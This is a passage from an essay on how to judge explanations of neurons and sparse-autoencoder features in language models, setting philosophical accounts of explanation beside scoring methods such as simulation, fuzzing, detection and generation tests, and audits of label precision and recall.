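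On Woodward's account, the label may explain why N was active. If N becomes active when we translate English passages into French, then either the language matters or something that changed with it does, such as accents, spelling or short words like "les". If N then stops being active when we strip the accents from the French passages, "active on accented letters" was the better explanation, even if the original label had predicted nearly every activation on ordinary text. Woodward's account therefore sets a stricter standard even for an input claim, which has to hold for deliberately edited passages as well as for passages as researchers find them.

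The label doesn't explain why the model wrote French, because it doesn't describe what would happen if someone switched N off. That requires an output claim, so Woodward's account supports the second standard, predicting the effects of intervention. Šekrst and Geld recount a test, published in 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model produced the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the original, which leaves some room for doubt, but the changed answer came from the original model.

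Critics object that Woodward's account is circular, because intervening on something means causing a change in it. Hempel's generation wanted to define causal notions in non-causal terms and would not have accepted this. Woodward replies that intervening requires some causal knowledge, but not the knowledge we are after. To test whether N affects the output, we only have to know that we changed N and that we didn't affect the output by some other path.

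That answer seems good enough for researchers, who can set an activation directly. But Makelov and colleagues described a misleading edit, which shows that the part about other paths matters in practice.

An intervention can also show that N matters without showing how. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) focuses on the how, using examples from biology. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When one brain cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, which changes the voltage of the second cell. Describing those steps explains how the signal gets across. If a scientist draws the process as A → B → C and can't say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation is incomplete.

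"Active on French text" leaves two such gaps. It omits how the earlier layers turn French words into an activation of N, and what the later layers do with N's output. Machamer and colleagues call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by such things as its inputs, outputs and changes of state, so on their account the label is at best one piece of an explanation. They treat a part's function as its role in a mechanism. "Raises the scores of French words when the passage is French" would therefore be closer to what they want. This again supports the second standard but requires more, since the label must both predict the right effect and fit into an account of how the network produces it.

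Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, criticises the mechanists for not doing enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. One difficulty is deciding which parts to describe, and in how much detail. This is acute for AI models, because we could print every multiplication between the French passage and the model's reply, and nobody would understand the reply any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a similar problem for Salmon's earlier causal account. Tracing every molecule in a gas would still leave out the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. A complete record of one computation likewise leaves out the fact, conveyed by the label, that almost any French passage would have activated N.

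Mechanists have generally declined to give strict conditions for what counts as a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they prefer descriptions that fit how scientists use the word. This is reasonable in neurobiology, where people broadly agree that the relevant parts are cells and receptors, but it helps less in interpretability, where researchers still disagree about whether the parts are neurons or features.

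### Unification and context

Philip Kitcher's account offers a way to choose among descriptions. He holds that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and that there should be strict limits on what fits each pattern. A pattern is roughly a set of sentences with blanks and instructions for filling them in. One of his examples is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A stands for a version of a gene and P for a trait. For neurons, a pattern might be "n is active on text in language l, and raises the scores of words in l". If this holds for N, and also for a German neuron and a Finnish one, a single pattern accounts for facts about all three.

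The label "active on French text" unifies thousands of separate activations, but it is also one more fact to accept about one neuron among a great many. Kitcher judges a derivation by whether it belongs to the set of patterns that best unifies everything we believe, so how well the label explains neuron N's activity depends partly on the labels of other neurons. It helps to explain that activity if the language pattern belongs to the set, and helps much less if N is a one-off. Kitcher's is the closest philosophical account to the fourth standard, compression, although he counts patterns and conclusions, while that standard counts bits.

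He also answers the flagpole problem. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and using it instead of the first would lose many, because many objects cast no shadow. The claim that a passage is French because N is active fails for the same reason. We already explain the language of a text by who wrote it and for whom, and that explanation also works for texts nobody has given to a model.

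Eric Barnes found a case where Kitcher's appeal to unification fails. Newton's laws let us derive the future positions of the planets from their present ones, and also the present positions from the future ones. The two derivations need the same kinds of premises and cover the same facts, so they are equally unified, but we think only the first explains anything. Kitcher can't easily reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, because he claims that our ordinary judgements about cause and effect come from unification. The same problem arises if a neuron N is active exactly when the model writes French. We can derive the output from N's activity or N's activity from the output, and we can't tell by counting argument patterns whether N causes the output or only indicates it.

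Roland's *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* raises a different worry, that people who are too keen on unification will impose structure that the world doesn't have. Roland finds Kitcher's response to this unsatisfactory. The same worry applies to a catalogue of neurons, where a researcher who has found twenty language neurons will be tempted to call N the twenty-first, even if it actually responds to accents.

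Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the context determines both the alternatives the questioner has in mind and the kind of information that counts as relevant. He thinks other accounts went wrong by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. On his view, whether the label explains N's activity depends on the question. If someone asks why N was active on this passage but not on the previous one, which was in English, "Because this one is French" is a good answer. If someone asks why N was active when its neighbour was not, the label answers the question only if the neighbour does not respond to French. If someone asks how training produced such a neuron, the label only restates what they want explained.

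This gives some support to the third standard, usefulness to people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes two ways an account of explanation can be practical. It can tie explanation to goals that people generally share, such as prediction and control, as Hempel's and Woodward's accounts do. Van Fraassen's account also makes explanation depend on the interests and background of whoever is asking. A researcher who tests whether labels help people find a hidden behaviour needs only the first, weaker idea.

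Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen places no limits on what counts as relevant. An astrologer could declare "astral influence" relevant and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules this out, but then his account gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something, as people who study neurons often do. It seems better to let the context settle which question someone is asking, and to hold that once the question is fully specified, whether the label answers it does not depend on who asks.

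### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on several of these traditions to find a principled way to choose between rival explanations of a model. They cite a case where two teams studying the same task produced contradictory but apparently valid explanations of the same model. They require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that meet these requirements by their virtues, which they take from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel and Oppenheim.

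| Virtue | An explanation has it to the extent that |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | it makes the data already collected probable |
| Descriptiveness | it makes each data point probable on its own |
| Co-explanation | it makes the data points more probable together than separately |
| Precision | it makes definite predictions that rule a lot out |
| Power and unification | its precision comes from single data points (power) or from connections among them (unification) |
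| Prior | it is plausible given what we already know |
| Consistency | it contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | it needs few entities, few bits or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
| Falsifiability | it has clear, testable consequences |
| Hard to vary | no small edit improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity |
| Nomologicity | it appeals to general laws about neural networks |

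"Precision" here has nothing to do with the precision that forms a pair with recall. Co-explanation has an exact definition:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose two passages come from the same document, which is equally likely to be all in French or all in English. Given the label "active on French text", the probability that N is active on each passage is 1/2. Because both passages are in the same language, N is active on both or neither, so the probability that it is active on both is also 1/2. If the passages were independent, that probability would be 1/4. The co-explanation is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, which is one bit.

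Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate several methods. Sorting a model's inputs or activations into clusters gives a simple, testable explanation but no causal chain. SAEs do well on falsifiability and take accuracy and simplicity into account, but they can be rather ad hoc because some features hardly affect the output and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Circuits, which are maps of how components work together on a task, give causal explanations, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few general principles about which ones to expect.

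Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs most highly. This method turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the model performs, and a good explanation yields a tight guarantee from a short computation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

The first three methods all rate poorly on general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. The same complaint could be made about the description "active on French text" when it is one entry among a million.

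They hold that the virtues are reliable signs of truth, so a researcher should believe the more virtuous explanation, not merely prefer it. They refer readers to a 2018 book by Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence. The connection to truth is clear for some virtues. For example, a label that correctly predicts N's activations on new passages has passed a test it could have failed. The connection is much less obvious for simplicity, which they rank among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

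There is a decent argument for it based on counting. At most $2^n$ different labels take $n$ bits to state. Suppose that each wrong label matches N's behaviour on a passage only by luck, with probability 1/2. The chance that it matches on $m$ independent passages is $2^{-m}$, so the expected number of wrong labels that match on all of them is at most

$$2^n \times 2^{-m} = 2^{\,n-m}$$

The chance that at least one wrong 20-bit label fits all 40 passages is about one in a million, so a short label that fits is unlikely to do so by coincidence. If labels can be long enough to list the 40 passages one by one, some wrong label is certain to fit.

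The argument deals only with coincidence, though. "Active on accented letters" is about as short as "active on French text" and will fit test passages in French and English nearly as well, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. We can find out which is right by removing the accents from the French passages and checking whether the neuron still activates.

Another problem is that simplicity can be measured in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and when two measures favour different explanations, they can't both favour the true one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length instead of by the number of active features avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave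 a principled way to choose the dictionary size, but they call the choice of measure an open problem.

Finally, the length of a label depends on the language it is written in. Salmon recounts Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. A speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". "French text" is a short label because English has a word for French. If N responds to French and Catalan but not to Spanish, the true label is longer than the false one "Romance languages", and there is no general reason for a network's categories to match our vocabulary.

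A language model's features may tend to match categories that have short English names, since people who use those categories wrote most of its training text. That could justify slightly favoring short labels before weighing the evidence, but not choosing one that fits the evidence worse. For example, the simplest label for the "starts with S" feature is false.

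## Correctness as predicting activations

Researchers most often test a label by giving it to someone along with some texts and asking them to predict how active the component will be on those texts. The first of the four standards defines correctness by this test, so a description is correct to the extent that someone who has only the description can predict the component's activations.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search models, five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage of text, and rated how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In the other three cases, the feature was active when the experts thought it wouldn't be. The features came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so predictions from a typical feature's description would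 probably be less accurate.

The argument for this standard is that a label describes when a component is active, so anyone who understands the label can predict the component's activity on a new text. If those predictions are consistently right on texts the explainer never saw, the label has probably captured a real regularity, because a label unrelated to the component's behaviour could match it only by luck. A label that leads to wrong predictions is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

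The standard also gives researchers a way to score vague labels. Huang and colleagues had to leave ambiguous sentences out of their test because it was unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark. A reader predicting the question mark's activation has to decide. If readers decide differently, some will be wrong, and the vague label will get a lower average score than a precise one would.

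The argument depends on four premises:

1. The label is an input claim. It would be unfair to reject "war" as an account of what a feature promotes because the feature is active on passages about business.
2. The reader's success comes from the label and not from other clues. This can fail badly: on 400 of OpenAI's neurons, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that ignored the labels outscored GPT-4's predictions.
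3. The reader is competent, and understands the label in the same way as the people who will eventually use it.
4. The test texts are a fair sample of the texts that the label is supposed to cover.

Nobody could afford to have medical experts check a million labels, so the reader is nearly always a language model, the scorer.

### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues turned the standard into a number in 2023. To compute their simulation score, a researcher goes through four steps:

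1. Choose some texts and record the neuron's real activation on every token.
2. Give the scorer the label and the texts, without the activations. For each token, the scorer assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 stands for the strongest activation.
3. Average those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the scorer gives 0 a probability of 50 percent, 6 a probability of 30 percent and 10 a probability of 20 percent, the predicted activation is 3.8.
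4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $p_i$ over all the tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the two averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions follow the real activations along a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

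Suppose a text has five tokens, with real activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and predicted activations (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2, so the deviations from the average are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). Multiplying them pair by pair and adding up gives 60, and their squares add up to 48 and 80. Therefore

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The score of 0.97 is nearly perfect, although the scorer missed one of the two active tokens. If it had found the weak token and missed the strong one, predicting (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), the correlation would have been exactly 0. Both predictions identify one of the two active tokens with no false positives, but correlation gives much more weight to large deviations from the mean. Correlation also ignores scale, so predicting (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would have scored 0.97 as well. A high simulation score is therefore mainly evidence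 that the label picks out the strongest activations.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much the weak activations matter to the model. Bills and colleagues had a second test that takes this into account. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, it involves running the model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones. Let $D_{\text{sim}}$ be the average distance between the model's normal output probabilities and its output probabilities after this replacement. Let $D_{\text{mean}}$ be the same distance when the replacement is a constant, the neuron's average activation. The ablation score is

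$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the constant shifts the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift it by only 0.004, the score is 0.6. A wrong prediction does not lower the score on a token where the neuron makes no difference to the output. The method still tests the input claim, because the scorer uses the label only to predict activations, not their effect on the output. It took a lot of compute to run, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

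Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most, as well as on random texts alone. Scores on the mixture were higher. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for using the mixture: a neuron with many unrelated functions may have no short, accurate label, and researchers may still want to know how well the method would work without that problem.

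The 2023 scores were poor, averaging 0.151 for GPT-2 XL's neurons, a correlation that accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in activations. About a thousand labels scored at least 0.8, which corresponds to at least 64 percent, but OpenAI described most of the neurons they belonged to as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

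Bills and colleagues also labelled directions in layer 10 instead of individual neurons. They started from random directions, and repeatedly labelled each one and adjusted it to fit the predictions made from its label. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that some neurons scored low because they have no short description. But a direction adjusted to fit its label is bound to score well, and it may not be one that the model uses.

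### Labels for every neuron in Llama

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released labels for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a good label as one from which a simulator can accurately predict the neuron's activation on any text. They used the simulation score to choose labels as well as to grade them. Their explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron, and they kept the one that scored highest on a set of 20 strongly activating texts and 5 random ones. The random texts were included to penalise labels that are too broad.

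One neuron in the last layer illustrates this selection. The texts that activated it included a notice to shareholders, a Russian passage about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about dark matter. A candidate label about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The selected label, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. All three would seem plausible without the scores, and someone glancing at the texts might well have preferred one of the first two.

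Choi and colleagues then compared their automated labels for 100 neurons with labels written by one of the authors, who could see the scores and revise. The automated labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The scorer was a small model they had trained on labels from a similar explainer, which might have favoured the automated labels. So they repeated the comparison using an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a prompt and no extra training. The automated labels still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

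The second comparison supports the ranking, but it also shows that a score means little on its own, because the same labels for the same neurons lost more than a third of their score when the scorer changed. The trained scorer may be better at the task and so give a truer picture of what the labels convey. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned connections between the wording of labels and activations that a person wouldn't see. In that case its predictions would be accurate, but a human reader would learn less from the labels than the score suggests.

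The procedure also varies between papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in automated scores. Its simulation prompt has the scorer give one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues asked for one per token. A "simulation score" of 0.6 can therefore mean different things in different papers. It seems safest to use the scores to compare labels within one set-up rather than as an absolute grade.

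Labelling and scoring the whole model cost about 21,000 dollars, or 4.6 cents per neuron. That is cheap for half a million neurons, but the largest feature dictionaries have many millions of entries and would cost much more at the same rate.

### Cheaper tests

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation spends effort on the wrong thing. An SAE feature is active on a tiny fraction of text, so most of the variation in its activations is between zero and not zero. Someone who knew only when the feature was active, and guessed its average strength each time, would already do well. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest, and propose four tests of it. (A fifth, intervention scoring, concerns effects on the model's output.)

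| Test | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | – |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | judges whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | measures how similar the label and the passage are | about $50 | 0.28 |
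| Surprisal | predicts the passage's words with and without the label | – | 0.15 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three tests. The lower price for simulation requires access to the probabilities the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models did not provide. The correlations measure how similarly the tests ranked 800 labels.

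In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time and predicts which passages activate the feature, but not where in the passage. Vague labels can make even this simple task ambiguous. The prompt includes a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the supplied answers, a passage about a tackle and a guard matches, but a passage about a defensive end doesn't. Both should match if the label covers all football positions, and neither should if it covers only tight ends. The answers would fit the label "offensive positions" instead.

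In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether all the marks are in the right place. This is similar to simulation, which for a sparse feature mostly means finding the active tokens. Unsurprisingly, fuzzing agreed best with simulation. It also agreed best with human ratings.

For the surprisal test, a scorer without chat training reads the label and then the passage, and the researchers measure how probable it found the passage's words. They do the same with a dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". The label's information value for passage $x$ is

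$$\log p(x \mid \text{label}) - \log p(x \mid \text{dummy})$$

If a passage about a bank becomes eight times as probable after the label "text related to banking", its information value is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A good label should give activating passages higher information values than other passages. In the embedding test, a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the researchers check whether the activating passages lie closest to the label. The score in both tests is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5.

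Some labels score well on one test and poorly on another, and the difference shows what is wrong with the label. One feature of Gemma 2 9B has a label that begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer correctly accepts a marked "is". It scores 0.43 on detection, because "is" and similar verbs occur nearly everywhere and the label doesn't specify which sentences activate the feature. A label about URLs with query parameters scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish marked links from other marked text, but the label doesn't specify which part of a link activates the feature.

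Another label describes logical operators and conjunctions, and the feature responds to words like "plus". Its simulation score is 0.73 because the scorer picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but its embedding score is 0.43 because that sentence doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A vague label about words that connect clauses or indicate movement shows the reverse pattern. It scores 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating sentences mention movement, and 0.04 on simulation because the scorer kept choosing the wrong words.

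A researcher can use detection to test whether a label identifies the right kind of passage, but needs fuzzing or simulation to test whether it identifies the exact word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, and suggest embedding for quickly sorting bad labels from good ones. For their main results, they used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation, and 100 inactive ones. The median label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while a randomly assigned label scored 0.51 on both, so the labels were well above chance but far from complete. They were also less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones, especially if the explainer had seen only the strongest.

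The choice of inactive passages matters too. Random ones are usually about something else, so they can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. Paulo and colleagues suggest using features with similar directions to find harder ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts this idea. For each feature, it uses 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 more in which a feature with a similar direction is active. A label that says only "punctuation" could do well on the random examples for a comma feature but fail when many of the inactive examples contain semicolons.

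### Writing new inputs from the label

All of these tests use existing passages. In a generation test, a model instead writes new inputs to fit the label, and researchers measure whether those inputs activate the component. This can answer questions that the collected passages don't, such as whether "marched forward" would activate Paulo and colleagues' feature for directional movement.

Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version for text called SASC. A language model writes text that fits the label, and the score is how much higher the average activation is on that text than on unrelated text, in standard deviations. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do something similar for image models. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the label describes. They then compare the neuron's activations on these pictures, $A_1$, with its activations on ordinary photographs of many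 different things, $A_0$. One of their two scores is the share of pairs in which the generated picture wins:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The other is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the photographs:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A_1} - \bar{A_0}}{s(A_0)}$$

Suppose three photographs give activations of 0, 2 and 4, and two generated pictures give 6 and 10. Every generated picture gives a higher activation than every photograph, so the AUC is 1. The photographs average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures average 8, so the MAD is 3. If both generated pictures had given 5, the AUC would still be 1, but the MAD would fall to 1.5.

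A generation test depends on the quality of the generator, so Kopf and colleagues checked theirs on neurons whose correct labels they knew. These were the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class, such as "coffee mug". For the classifier ResNet18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. The neurons responded only slightly more to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same thing. CoSy is still used, for example in the evaluations in *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method for describing neurons in image models.

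Generation tests are good at catching labels that are too broad, because some of the inputs generated from such a label won't activate the component, but they are much worse at catching labels that are too narrow. For example, a neuron might respond equally to all dogs but be labeled "poodles". If 5 percent of the comparison photographs show dogs, a generated poodle activates the neuron more than the other 95 percent do and ties on average with the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.975. The label scores close to the maximum of 1 even though it leaves out most of what activates the neuron. A detection test on a sample of the neuron's own activating images would reveal the error, because most of them would show other breeds. Generation therefore mainly tests precision, and testing recall requires inputs that are known to activate the component.

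Researchers have also used generated inputs to compare rival descriptions. In the evaluation of MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on image models, GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each of three competing descriptions, half meant to activate the component and half unrelated. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts most likely to activate the component and the seven least likely from all 42. The images used to judge a description could therefore include some generated from prompts written for its rivals.

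### Prediction on a current model

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire applied several of these tests to the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents that could run experiments on a neuron wrote the descriptions, whereas Bills and colleagues' explainer had only a fixed list of excerpts. Tigges and colleagues also differ in what they describe. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and they sort its activity into modes, each with its own computational function. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare "Tornado" mode.

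The judge model's 95 percent accuracy on detection comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the alternative passages are random text. A judge who knew only that a neuron was related to American places might do well on it. The test would need to include passages about Utah or Wyoming to show that "Colorado" was the better label.

The simulation test is more demanding. It removes a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and measures how much of the damage a scorer can undo by supplying activations token by token from the description. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage, with strong activations only. If ablation does 10 units of damage and 8 of them are restorable, 73 percent is about 5.8 units. Like the 2023 ablation score, this measure weights each mistake by its effect on the output, which makes it more informative than a correlation.

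It also partly justifies the emphasis on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that is right, a label that misses a weak activation, like the missed token in the worked example, usually misses something with little influence on the model. inneratom-ai points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, so the pattern may not be general.

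In the third result, a generation test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a description that merely summarised the strongest passages would give little help in beating them. But like all generation tests, it can miss what a description leaves out. Text about Colorado could activate a neuron more strongly than any collected passage without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

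testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that everything here depends on which prompts and documents Tigges and colleagues used. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The post lists kinds of text it would like to see: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple test of usefulness, which is whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than we could learn by just reading the prompt.

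OpenAI raised this objection in 2023, conceding that even its high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unusual text because they described a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The record-breaking text partly answers the objection by showing that descriptions can hold beyond the collection. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels scored nearly the same on two different collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But 15 percent of one dictionary's features were never active on the first collection, and so couldn't be labelled, compared with 1 percent on a sample of the second, which was closer to the autoencoder's training data. Both collections also consist of fairly ordinary text, unlike gibberish or an attempted jailbreak.

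None of this refutes the prediction standard. The standard requires a fair sample of the texts a label is meant to cover, but it doesn't specify which texts those are. Someone who wants to know how a model handles news articles can reasonably rely on a label tested on news articles, but a safety auditor looking for the neuron that responds to jailbreaks would need a label that lets the scorer predict the neuron's activations on jailbreaks.

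## What a high prediction score does not establish

A description can score well on a prediction test and still be false as an input claim. Huang and colleagues showed this by auditing OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6 percent. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether sentences containing them activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label.

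Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the strings that fit their labels. Recall averaged 0.50, so about half of the strings that activated the neurons didn't fit their labels. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the real labels do contain some information about the neurons, but they were much less accurate than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. The neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" and not on "2003". Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" in one sentence and inactive on "herself" in another.

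Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure can seem uninformative over such a narrow range.

The audit counted any activation above zero, while the simulation score mostly reflects strong activations. A label meant only for strong activations would therefore have low recall in the audit even if it described them correctly. This difference can't explain the low precision, which comes from strings that fit the label but didn't activate the neuron at all.

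Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how such a label can get a perfect score. The neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score comes from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The label is right about the first five, which all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If 0.1 percent of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is

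$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

The wrong label therefore gets a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. A random sample would need about 3,000 passages to have a 95 percent chance of including "2001". Sampling test strings from the label requires far fewer. If each string is equally likely to contain "2000" or "2001", ten strings will miss the error only about once in a thousand tries.

### Labels that are too broad

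The research group EleutherAI gives a more typical example, a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". A scorer given the broad label could predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation with the feature's real activations.

A label that is too broad can still score well on a detection test if the word it names is rare. Suppose one passage in 500 contains "stop", but only one in 5,000 contains "stop" and activates the feature. The label "stop" then has a precision of 0.1, because only a tenth of the passages that fit it activate the feature. Suppose the test uses 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, and the scorer picks every passage that contains "stop". It gets all the activating passages right. The inactive sample includes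 an average of only 0.09 passages with "stop", so the scorer's expected accuracy is 99.9 percent.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises the simulation score for depending too much on recall. This is compatible with the audit, in which recall was lower than precision, because the two concern different activations. The usual test measures whether a label covers the strongest activations, and labels written from the passages containing those activations tend to do so. The audit also included weak activations, which the labels often missed.

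Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer was extremely expensive, so the 2024 paper also tried a cheaper kind of description, made of short word sequences with wildcards. A computer can check these against a whole corpus, but they can't express much. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar idea to measure how common over-broad labels are. About half of the features had essentially perfect descriptions (F1 of at least 0.995) when regular expressions, which are exact text-matching patterns, served as the ground truth. The other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees.

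Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also propose using inactive sentences similar to the activating ones as harder negatives. In the "stop" example, a tester could choose 50 inactive passages that all contain "stop". The broad label would then get every one wrong, and its accuracy would fall from 99.9 percent to 50 percent. A label that mentioned "don't" and "won't" would still do well.

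A tester can also have a language model search for negatives instead of choosing them in advance. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for features that supposedly detect reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing activations on reasoning with activations on other text, which can just as easily pick out a feature for words that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore". The paper tested whether inserting tokens into other text was enough to activate the features, and used a language model to look for counterexamples. None of the candidates met its criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

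Harder negatives fix much of the problem, but they have to include the right contrast. Fifty passages with "stop" would not expose a label that was too broad in some other way. Harder negatives also make errors look more common than they are in ordinary text, so a tester who wants to know how often a label will mislead someone still needs a random sample. Even a label that passes may fit many other features equally well, which McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls descriptive collision.

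### Labels that hold on only one corpus

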